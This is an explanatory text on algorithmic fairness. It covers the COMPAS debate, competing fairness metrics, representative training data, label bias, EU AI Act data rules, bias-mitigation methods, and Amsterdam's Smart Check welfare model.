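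Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk COMPAS rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. The adjustment did not include defendants' answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, which may account for some of the remaining disparity.

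ProPublica's data contained an error, though it did not undermine the main finding. The reporters kept some reoffenders whom COMPAS had scored too recently for a full two-year follow-up, but removed non-reoffenders scored just as recently. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the error, which lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The precision figures of 63% and 59% are therefore too high. The false positive rates hardly change because they are calculated only among people who did not reoffend.

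### Arguments for each measure

Calibration and equal precision matter most to the person using the score. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one group than for another, a judge would have an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. But calibration does little to protect the people being scored. The bank could ignore everything it knows about applicants in group B and give each of them a score of 0.4, their base rate. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.8 the bank would refuse everyone in the group, including the 400 who would have repaid.

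Equal error rates matter most to the people who are misclassified. Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average difference in sentence between non-reoffenders in two groups is that amount multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures and an extra 12 months, Black non-reoffenders would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white non-reoffenders. If a high score instead brings extra support, a false positive may benefit the person. For loans and jobs, where the main worry is that qualified people get refused, equal opportunity may be enough. Equalised odds is the better choice if wrongful approvals also do harm, as when people take on debts they cannot repay.

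Northpointe's objection still has some merit. A model that applies one threshold to everyone can make more errors in one group only because more of that group's members are close to the threshold. Equalizing error rates can then require the bank to treat equally risky people differently.

Demographic parity can be measured without labels, so biased labels cannot distort it. Chouldechova considers it suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may favour equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Careless decisions can also satisfy it. To match group A's 560 approvals, the bank could randomly approve 120 of the 560 people it had refused in group B. Only 80 of those 560 would repay, so the extra loans would go to about 17 people who repay and 103 who default. The approval rates would be equal, but group B would be worse off if default ruins people's credit.

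### What measurement needs

An auditor has to know who belongs to which group. Under the EEOC guidelines, employers should keep selection records by race and sex, and agencies may infer adverse impact if those records are missing and the group is under-represented in the job. Such information may become scarcer in the United States, where a proposed rule from the EEOC (2026) would end employers' reports on the make-up of their workforce. Elsewhere, the law may not permit an organisation to use sensitive data for testing. Even available records may not match how people see themselves. ProPublica, for example, relied on the race that the sheriff's office had recorded.

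An audit also needs enough cases in each group. Suppose 50 of a bank's applicants are recent arrivals in the country, 20 of them would repay, and the model approves 16 of those 20. The true positive rate is 80%, but a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 58% to 92%. For the 600 good borrowers in group A, the same rate has an interval of 77% to 83%. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether the model treats recent arrivals much worse than group A or somewhat better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 80% and 75%, an auditor would need about 1,100 good borrowers in each group. Combining attributes such as age, sex and race quickly produces groups far smaller than that.

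Labels are a harder problem because collecting more of them may not help. A lender can calculate precision from its own records but not the true positive rate, which also depends on how many of the people it refused would have repaid. It can estimate that rate by lending to a small random sample of applicants below the threshold and accepting the losses. Criminal justice records show arrests, and many offences never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If offenders in one group are more likely to be caught, every error rate in the COMPAS table could be misleading.

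Researchers can measure the effect of bad labels when they also have better ones. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, did this for segmentation models, which mark the parts of a breast cancer scan that belong to a tumour. Their dataset had two outlines of each tumour, one by expert radiologists and one by existing software, and the software's outlines were less accurate for younger patients.

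Parikh and colleagues trained a model on the experts' outlines, using 349 patients from each of three age groups, and then tested it against both the experts' outlines and the software's. They measured overlap with the Dice score, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines). Against the experts' outlines, the model averaged 0.730 for patients aged 40 or under and 0.770 for those aged 55 or over, a gap of 0.040. Against the software's outlines, the gap appeared to be 0.056, or 40% too large, an effect they call a "biased ruler".

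In their experiment, Parikh and colleagues found that flawed labels exaggerated a disparity, but they warn that such labels could also hide one. Their estimate of the true disparity, a gap of 0.040, is itself uncertain because it has a margin of error of about 0.03 with 349 patients per group, and because the experts may also have found younger patients' tumours harder to outline.

Training on the software's outlines also widened the gap. The resulting model had a gap of 0.066 when checked against the experts, compared with 0.040 for the model trained on expert outlines. The researchers also compared how often each age group received a good outline, defined as a Dice score above 0.8. The rate for younger patients fell from 87% of the older patients' rate to 79%, just below four-fifths.

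## Does representative data make a model fair?

When a model makes more mistakes about one group than another, people often propose collecting more data about that group. This can work well if the mistakes come from having too few cases. It helps much less if the label is badly chosen, as in the American hospital algorithm, which used medical costs as a proxy for illness. Asking for "representative" data is also ambiguous, because the word has several meanings and each requires a different dataset.

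### Three meanings of "representative"

A dataset usually counts as representative if groups appear in it in the same proportions as in the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, call such a sample a "miniature". They contrast it with "coverage", where the sample includes every relevant kind of case, in any proportions. A third meaning is that all groups are the same size. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, measure representativeness as closeness to a target mix of groups. When they tested sampling methods, they set that target at 50:50 for every attribute, regardless of the proportions in the population.

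Suppose a lender wants to train a model on 3,000 past loans. Of its borrowers, 94% have always lived in the country, 5% moved there long ago and 1% arrived recently.

| Meaning | Always lived there | Moved long ago | Arrived recently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching population shares | 2,820 | 150 | 30 |
| Equal group sizes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coverage (here, at least 200 of each) | 200 or more | 200 or more | 200 or more |

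If 80% of recent arrivals repay, the sample that matches the population contains only about six who defaulted. Six cases are too few to estimate how default among recent arrivals depends on income, debts and a dozen other features. If the lender also wants to compare men and women in three age bands, it has about five recent arrivals for each combination of sex and age band.

A matching sample can also miss some people. If one borrower in 2,000 is a recent arrival with a disability, a random sample of 3,000 has a 22% chance of including none. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe the same difficulty in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers could balance its demographics for only one attribute at a time, because balancing combinations such as race and gender left too few pictures.

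Statisticians have argued over the word "representative" for more than a century. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the debate to 1895, when Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-planned sample could serve as an "approximate miniature" of a country. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman shifted attention from the sample to the method of drawing it. If everyone's chance of selection is known, a statistician can deliberately oversample a small group and correct for it afterwards. For example, if the lender samples 1,000 borrowers from each group, it can still estimate its overall default rate by counting each recent arrival as 0.03 of a person and each lifelong resident as 2.82.

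Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can match its population on every variable. A developer who calls a dataset representative therefore needs to say which population it represents and on which attributes.

### The case for better representation

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found that they made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021), citing a 2019 re-audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, reports that the companies then collected extra data to reduce these errors. This often improved the systems' overall accuracy too, so serving one group better did not have to mean serving others worse.

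This is strong evidence that the disparities were avoidable, but weaker evidence about the effect of the training data alone, because comparing a commercial product before and after an audit cannot separate the effect of new data from that of any other changes the company made.

The Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948, produced a widely used formula for predicting heart disease. Its original participants were nearly all white, and it began recruiting a more diverse group only in 1994. Borza and colleagues describe how the formula predicted risk inaccurately for non-white populations. Researchers then kept the same risk factors but recalculated their weights using data from racially diverse groups of patients, and the new formulas predicted about equally well across racial groups. Because the risk factors stayed the same, the choice of risk factors cannot explain the improvement. It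 probably also helped that doctors can record heart disease more reliably than, for example, police can record crime.

### What more data can and cannot reduce

Rolf and colleagues propose a formula for how a group's error depends on the amount of training data:

error of group g = s_g² / n_g^p + t_g² / n^q + d_g

n_g is the number of training cases from group g, and n is the total across all groups. The first term shrinks as the group's own cases increase. The second shrinks as the whole dataset grows, because some of what a model learns from one group applies to others. The constants s_g and t_g set the size of these two terms, and p and q set how fast they shrink. The last term, d_g, is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

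Suppose s is 1 and t is 0 for both groups, p is 1/2, and d is 0.05 for group A and 0.12 for group B. Group A has 10,000 cases, so its error is 1/√10,000 + 0.05 = 0.06. Group B has 400 cases, so its error is 1/√400 + 0.12 = 0.17. Raising B to 10,000 cases cuts its error to 0.13 and the gap between the groups from 0.11 to 0.07. If equal numbers of cases are then added to both groups, the gap stays at 0.07, the difference between their values of d. Adding cases only to B narrows the gap towards 0.06, because B's error cannot drop below 0.12.

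Reducing d_g requires a different kind of change, such as finding features that are more informative about group B or using a more flexible model. Rolf and colleagues also assume that the labels are meaningful for every group. They warn that if annotators systematically misdescribe some groups, choosing the best mix of data for predicting those labels will not serve the real goal.

The formula also gives the mix of groups that minimizes error across the whole population when the total number of cases is fixed. If γ_g is group g's share of the population, its best share of the training data is proportional to (γ_g × s_g²)^(1/(p+1)). This follows because, at the best mix, one more case from any group would reduce the overall error by the same amount.

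With s equal in both groups and p = 1/2, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the training data, because an extra case reduces error more in a group with few cases. In a dataset of 10,000, increasing the small group's share from 10% to 19% cuts the first term of its error from 0.032 to 0.023 and raises the large group's from 0.0105 to 0.0111. The average over the population falls only slightly, from 0.0126 to 0.0123.

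The share of data for each group that minimizes total error does not depend on the group's error floor, d_g, so a group with a high floor gets no extra data because of it. A mix chosen to minimize total error can therefore leave a large gap in error between groups.

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets, including photographs of skin lesions, book reviews and census records. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of one group from 0 to 100%. Overall error changed little across the middle of the range, while the error for individual groups could change considerably. For the skin photographs, overall error rose sharply when patients aged 55 and over made up less than a fifth of the training data.

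Adding data often improved predictions more slowly than in the worked example. For the older skin patients, the best estimate of p was about 0.2, so halving the first term takes about 32 times as many photographs, compared with four times when p is 1/2. The estimate of t for this group was close to zero, which suggests that photographs of younger patients hardly improved predictions for older ones. Data from both groups did improve predictions for younger patients.

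These estimates are rough because quite different constants can fit the same results. In one experiment, the researchers used 5,000 book reviews to predict the best mix of two genres for a larger dataset. On average, the predicted mix reduced the worst group's error more than matching the population or splitting the data equally did. But for a dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten random draws of the initial 5,000.

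Extra data can also make a model worse. Of 16,965 skin photographs, 7,401 came from a single study in which every lesion was benign. Training without that study raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on photographs from the other studies. The AUC is the probability that a model rates a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

### Groups that are harder to predict

Even a perfectly representative sample gives unequal accuracy if one group's outcomes are harder to predict. Borza and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a single feature predicts the outcome, but with random noise that varies more in one group. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of cases, the expected difference in error between groups 0 and 1 is:

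√(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁)

The difference is zero when n₀/n₁ = (σ₀/σ₁)². If the noise is twice as large in group 0 as in group 1, group 0 needs four times as many cases.

Suppose that 10% of a bank's borrowers are self-employed and that their income predicts repayment with twice as much noise as employees' income does. A representative sample of 10,000 borrowers would have 1,000 self-employed people and 9,000 employees. Equal accuracy for the two groups would require 8,000 self-employed people and 2,000 employees. A representative sample would have that mix only if self-employed borrowers outnumbered employees four to one.

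This formula has no counterpart to d_g, so with enough data from both groups the gap shrinks towards zero, whatever each group's share of the data. Borza and colleagues' own experiments were less encouraging. They used 48,612 intensive-care records to train models that predict whether a patient will recover, varying one group's share of each 2,000-record training set from 0 to 100%.

When they drew records directly from the whole collection, a group's predictions generally improved, or at least did not get worse, as its share of the records grew. For age, they found a mix that gave both groups the same AUC. For ethnicity and gender, one group got better predictions than the other at every mix.

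The researchers then selected hospitals and took whatever patients each one supplied, as large medical studies often have to do. In the comparisons by ethnicity and gender, raising one group's share above its share of the test data now made predictions worse for everybody. Two methods of choosing hospitals gave similar results, so Borza and colleagues attribute the problem to sampling by hospital rather than to either method. This is probably because hospitals with more patients from one group also differ in other ways, such as how they treat patients or keep records, so recruiting at them to correct a study's demographics also changes the mix of those practices in its data.

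In a dataset of census incomes, changing the mix by race, age or gender made little difference except when a group's share of the data was near 0 or 100%. Making the model more flexible, with more and deeper decision trees, helped more. It narrowed the gap in true positive rates between women and men whatever the mix, and usually improved overall accuracy. This would fit Rolf and colleagues' formula if part of the gap lay in d_g and the original model was too simple to reduce it.

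### Missing people and wrong labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) directly compared the effects of missing data and wrong labels in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, using seven datasets common in fairness research. In one set of experiments, they removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data. In the other, they kept everyone but changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive training labels to negative, as if a bank had recorded good borrowers as defaulters. They did not change the test data, and they repeated each experiment ten times.

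The table gives the average gap in equal opportunity, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the unaltered data.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Unaltered | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
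| Census income, women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21* | 0.21* | 0.55* |
| Census income, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29* | 0.43* | 0.63* |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Community crime, non-white | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67* |
| Census employment, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German loans, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25* |
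| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06* | 0.09* | 0.48* |
| Skin conditions, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16* | 0.28* |

Removing 80% of the group never changed the gap by more than 0.03. Even removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two cases, and it narrowed the gap among unmarried people. Flipping a fifth of the positive labels widened the gap in seven of the eight comparisons, four of them significantly.

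If income and debts predict repayment in the same way for two groups, a model can learn the pattern from one and apply it to the other. But wrong labels teach it a false pattern for the affected group. The damage is greatest where the features contain strong proxies for the protected attribute, because the model can then lower that group's scores specifically. Ceccon and colleagues could predict the protected attribute from the other features with an AUC above 0.93 in the income and chest X-ray data, but below 0.70 in the employment and COMPAS data, where flipping labels had little effect on the gap. When proxies are weak, the false pattern can affect predictions for everyone. In the employment data, flipping the non-white group's labels also lowered the true positive rate for white people.

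Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two kinds of damage, and concluded that when a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, leaving the group out of training may be better than including it. The evidence for this is thin, because in seven of the eight comparisons the difference between including and excluding the group was no larger than one standard deviation across the ten runs. The exception was unmarried people in the income data, but excluding them had narrowed the gap even when the labels were unaltered.

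Some of the smaller results in the table are also uncertain. For example, the unaltered gap for young German borrowers was 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of removing these borrowers. The "unaltered" labels may themselves be wrong, since the COMPAS data record arrests rather than crimes. The results do not show how often a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong in practice, but they do show that a developer who checks only the number of people in each group can overlook the more serious problem of incorrect labels.

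### When a group's share matters

These results seem hard to reconcile with the experience of the face-analysis companies. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) offers a possible explanation. A neural network turns each case into an internal representation, a list of numbers from which its last layer calculates the answer. The paper proposes that a group's share of the training data matters when the network represents that group differently from others with the same label. If the representations overlap, the network can apply what it learns from one group to another.

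They demonstrate the idea with a network that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Half the comparisons split the digits by colour, red or green, and the other half by value, low or high. Colour is irrelevant to the answer, and a network trained only on digits of one colour did about equally well on the other. But a network has to learn roughly what a 7 looks like to classify it as odd, and accuracy on high digits fell sharply as their share of the training data dropped. The internal representations of low and high digits were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits.

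The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups' representations fall in any region. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Alloula and colleagues compare two versions of the last layer that differ only because of the mix of groups used to train them. They prove that if the distance is at most ε for each label, a group's accuracy can differ between the two versions by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. With a distance of 0.01 and equal overall accuracy, the group's accuracy can change by at most two percentage points.

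A small distance guarantees that the mix cannot matter much, but the mix may not matter much even when the distance is large. The researchers therefore also tested chest X-rays, skin photographs and online comments, training the last layer on eleven datasets of equal size in which a group's share rose from 0 to 100%. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its training data contained only older patients or none. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on photographs from one source when its training data included none from that source.

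The distance between representations predicted these differences better than three common explanations did. A group did not reliably benefit from a larger share if it had been rare in the original training data, if the model had initially served it badly, or if one label was much more common than the other in that group. The relationship with distance also held when the researchers retrained whole networks, although the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. When they altered the training to bring representations closer together, performance depended less on the mix. This supports a causal link, but they call the evidence preliminary.

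Alloula and colleagues then applied the method to two large radiology models that other researchers had trained on more than a million images. The models' representations differed most by imaging factors, such as the angle of the X-ray, and less by age, ethnicity or gender. As predicted, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by imaging procedure or angle raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points.

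A hospital could use this distance to decide which data to collect. Relying on it alone would be risky because the estimates are unreliable for small groups, which are often the groups of most concern. The experiments also used binary predictions and broad categories, so a model that is insensitive to the share of "non-white" patients may still depend on the share of a particular ethnic group. The theory would fit the face-analysis case if those systems had represented darker faces differently from lighter ones, but Alloula and colleagues did not test any such systems.

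### Representation in test data

Even if a group's share of the data makes no difference in training, the developer still needs enough of its members to test the model. Suppose a model is correct for 95% of the people in a large group and 60% of those in a group that makes up the remaining 1% of the population. Its overall accuracy is 94.65%, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the problem.

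A representative test set often has too few cases to reveal it either. To estimate a true positive rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the lender needs about 250 recent arrivals who would repay. If 80% of recent arrivals repay, it must test about 310 of them. A test set with recent arrivals at their 1% population share would need about 31,000 people to include that many. The lender can instead deliberately include 310 recent arrivals in a smaller test set and, as in Neyman's method, weight the groups back to their population shares when it calculates overall accuracy.

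For this reason, Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups mainly for testing, though they warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. Their advice makes sense when a group's share of the training data has little effect on the model. It would have been wrong for the non-white patients in the Framingham example, who needed a formula derived from data on people like them. A developer can check which case applies by training the model with and without part of the group's data and comparing the results on the same test cases.

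Adding test cases does not help if their labels contain the same errors as the training labels. This can happen when inspectors check benefit claims more thoroughly in one town than in another. In that case, checking a few hundred outcomes is a better use of money than buying thousands of extra records.

### The cost of collecting more data

Rolf and colleagues caution that targeted collection can place an unfair burden of surveillance on a group or bypass its members' consent. The burden is heavier for small groups. If the lender has 100,000 borrowers and wants 1,000 records from each group, it needs about one in 94 of the lifelong residents but all 1,000 recent arrivals, so the sample falls short if any recent arrival declines.

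Consent is also less free when the organisation asking for data controls something the person needs. Someone who was refused a loan may agree to share bank statements "to improve the model" because saying no feels risky. If the organisation buys the data from a broker instead, the people in the records may never learn about the new use. Removing names gives limited protection in a small group, because details such as age, town and country of birth may together identify someone.

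Data about some groups is scarce because their members have reasons to avoid being recorded. The parents whom the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued for fraud, for example, could reasonably object to giving the government more personal information to build a fairer fraud model. But Borza and colleagues note that unrepresentative medical datasets may weaken trust in research, and the Framingham case shows that they can also lead to worse predictions for patients. Developers therefore have a stronger case for collecting more data when they have evidence that it will improve predictions or reveal errors than when they only want the dataset to look demographically balanced.

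### What EU law requires of data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets standards for the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, including many used for credit scoring and hiring. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Their statistical properties must also suit the people on whom the system will be used. A lender will use its system on future applicants, so data on past borrowers may fall short because they omit everyone the lender refused, even if they describe the borrowers perfectly.

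Developers must also examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act does not set a minimum number of cases or specify which meaning of "representative" applies. Ceccon and colleagues think this kind of vagueness creates legal uncertainty, though it also leaves room for different applications. If the Act had required data to match population shares, the lender would still have had 30 recent arrivals in its data. The requirement on errors may matter more than the one on representation, given how much harm flipped labels did in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments.

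Testing for bias can require data that privacy law restricts. The "special categories" in EU data protection law include ethnic origin, health and political opinions, but not age or sex. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data for bias testing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the revised text refers to a new Article 4a instead, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The changes took effect on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, although the same package postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

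Under the new article, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" use special categories of data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions. Developers may use this data only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would be inadequate. They must also limit its re-use, keep it secure and delete it after correcting the bias.

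Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the permission, previously limited to developers of high-risk systems, now also covers deployers of those systems and developers and deployers of other AI. These added groups may use the data only where strictly necessary to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank that buys its credit model can therefore test the model on its own applicants by ethnic origin if it meets these conditions, instead of relying on the supplier's results from a different population.

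In January 2026, while the amendments were under discussion, European data protection authorities issued a joint opinion, reported by the National Law Review, that recommended keeping the test of strict necessity, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. The duty to delete the data protects applicants but makes repeated testing harder. If a bank corrects a bias, deletes the ethnicity records and then sees its mix of applicants change, it may have to ask people for the same information again.

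## Can a biased model be repaired?

A developer who finds that a model harms one group can change the label, training data, features, fitting method or threshold, or withdraw the model. The right choice depends on how the bias arose. *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) sorts the standard statistical remedies by whether they alter the training data, the training process or the model's output. Most of these remedies assume that the label is suitable, so a developer should check the label first.

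### Changing labels and training data

If the label measures the wrong thing, the most direct remedy is to predict something else. Researchers did this with the American hospital algorithm, replacing future cost with an index that combined cost and health. This only works if someone has recorded a better measure.

If the label is right but the records are wrong for one group, experts can re-check a random sample of cases and correct them. Re-checking costs money and, for benefit claims, puts some people through a second inspection. Neither remedy treats anyone differently because of their group, so both carry less legal risk than most alternatives.

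An easier repair is reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more in training and others for less. A common rule gives each case from group g with label y the weight P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y), where P is a share of the training data. Suppose the bank trains on 1,000 past borrowers from each group, of whom 600 repaid in group A and 400 in group B. Group A's repaid loans get a weight of 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83 and its defaults 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25, and group B's weights are the reverse. In the weighted data both groups repay half the time, so a proxy for group membership no longer helps to predict default. Resampling has the same effect but duplicates or drops cases instead of weighting them.

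Reweighting is appropriate when a difference between groups comes from faulty records. If group B really does default more often for reasons the other features don't capture, reweighting makes the model underestimate that group's risk, and more people in group B get loans they cannot repay.

### Changing features and training

Removing proxies is the usual remedy in American lending, where anti-discrimination law has applied to credit scoring for about 50 years. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Most who described a remedy used "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one feature, retrains the model and checks whether the gap between groups shrinks. Some lenders also keep green, yellow and red lists of features.

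Drop-one analysis, in which a lender removes one input at a time, made sense when a model had a dozen inputs. When a model has hundreds of weak proxies, the remaining ones make up for whichever one is removed. One engineer told the researchers that the method "doesn't work anymore", and several others thought complex models needed newer methods.

One newer method builds fairness into training. The computer minimizes prediction error + λ × (gap between groups), where λ is a number the developer chooses. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training, and raising it narrows the gap, usually with some loss of accuracy. The developer needs access to the training process and must know which group each past borrower belonged to.

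American law bars "disparate treatment", meaning decisions based on a protected attribute such as race. Many lenders take this to forbid any use of data on protected attributes while building a model. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading, but because of it many lenders let only a separate compliance team see data on race, which the team often estimates from surnames and addresses. One engineer described developers who learned that their model had failed the fairness test but could not see the results, so they did not know what to change.

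### Setting thresholds by group

A bank can also keep the model and change the approval threshold for one group. In the loan example, the bank approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B. Suppose its scores are calibrated, it earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $2,000 on a default, and its threshold is 0.67 for everyone. If it lowers group B's threshold to 0.55, 60 more people qualify, of whom 36 would repay.

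| Group B (1,000 applicants) | Threshold 0.67 | Threshold 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 440 | 500 |
| Approved and repay | 320 | 356 |
| Approved and default | 120 | 144 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 80 | 44 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 24% |
| Profit | $80,000 | $68,000 |

The change raises the ratio of approval rates from 0.79 to 0.89, which meets the four-fifths guideline, although eight more approvals would have been enough to meet it. It costs the bank $12,000, and 24 more people default. It also ends equal opportunity, because the true positive rate is still 80% in group A but no longer 80% in group B.

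Using a separate threshold for each group is the easiest remedy to apply but the hardest to defend in court. The lender refuses an applicant from group A who scores 0.60 and approves an applicant from group B with the same score, which is clear disparate treatment. In the United Kingdom, according to Waller and colleagues, changing an outcome because of a protected attribute is also unlawful except in special cases.

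### The search for a less discriminatory model

A developer can avoid much of this legal risk by training many models without protected attributes and using group data only to choose among them. Training usually involves chance, for example in the choice of past cases set aside for testing, so repeating it gives a model that is about as accurate but makes mistakes about different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a developer can therefore almost certainly find a less discriminatory model than the first, although finding the least discriminatory one is difficult.

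For *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) drew samples of 3,000 people from public census and mortgage data and trained 5,000 models of each type on each sample. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. In most cases, choosing the model with the smallest gap would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

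Hays and colleagues also worked out when a developer can reasonably stop training new models. If training one more model costs c and each unit of reduction in the gap is worth b, the search should continue while b × (expected reduction) is greater than c. The expected reduction falls quickly. When t models have come from the same random process, the next one has a 1 / (t + 1) chance of beating them all, which is below 2% after 60. Their method calculates an upper limit on the expected reduction that holds with, say, 95% confidence, so that a firm can show a court that further retraining was unlikely to help. In their experiments, each extra model after about 60 reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent, and training one cost far less than a cent. Banks have far more data, which probably makes retrained models more alike and certainly makes them more expensive to train.

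*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that group sizes and base rates also limit the possible combinations of accuracy and disparity. In the loan example, a perfect model would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. Each mistake changes the decision for only one applicant, so if a model is wrong about a share e of all applicants, the gap is at least 20% − 2e. A model with 95% accuracy must therefore have a gap of at least 10 percentage points. At 80% accuracy, which is the accuracy of the bank's model, the gap could in principle be zero, though the available features may not allow it.

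Laufer and colleagues also prove that the search is computationally intractable in general, but they expect approximate methods to work well enough in practice. It is harder to tell whether an apparent improvement is real. For example, a useless rule that memorizes which past borrowers repaid and approves every new applicant has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new. Laufer and colleagues therefore think courts have to judge whether an alternative is reasonable, not just compare its numbers. A milder version of this problem affects any search, because the best score among 60 models on one test set is partly due to luck, and the developer needs fresh data to find out how good that model is. Outsiders usually need the model itself or much of its training data to show that a fairer one exists, according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025).

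Among lenders, the main limit on repairing a biased model seems to be willingness. A few firms in Black and colleagues' study generated thousands of candidate models and took the fairest one within 1–2% of the best performance. Others accepted no loss in performance. One interviewee asked why firms that let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Executives can reject the fairer model and accept the legal risk.

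None of the interviewees came from smaller institutions, and they may have described their employers too favorably. They said that inspections by regulators, more than lawsuits, made firms search at all. That pressure has weakened since the interviews, because the federal consumer finance regulator has removed disparate-impact liability from its credit rules.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to repair a model under better conditions than most. The city checks welfare applications for errors, and caseworkers pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which applications to investigate. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside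 Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

The city put extensive safeguards in place. The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It was a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects the score. The city commissioned assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes a procedure in which one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it and a third would make the decision.

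The city also consulted its Participation Council, made up of benefit recipients and their advocates. It dropped age and some other variables because the council objected to them. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate.

The training data had serious weaknesses. The data came from about 3,400 past investigations, so any prejudice among caseworkers could affect the labels, and the city admitted that staff applied the label "investigation-worthy" subjectively. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. These figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records,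 so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals.

The city chose to equalize the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of all applicants in each group. Its first model failed this test, wrongly flagging 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. Among applicants who did not need investigating, it flagged 43.9% of the non-Dutch and 25.9% of the Dutch. But 39.6% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3% of those on non-Dutch applicants, so on that measure the model was harsher on the Dutch. The measures conflict because the groups have different base rates. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as needing investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants.

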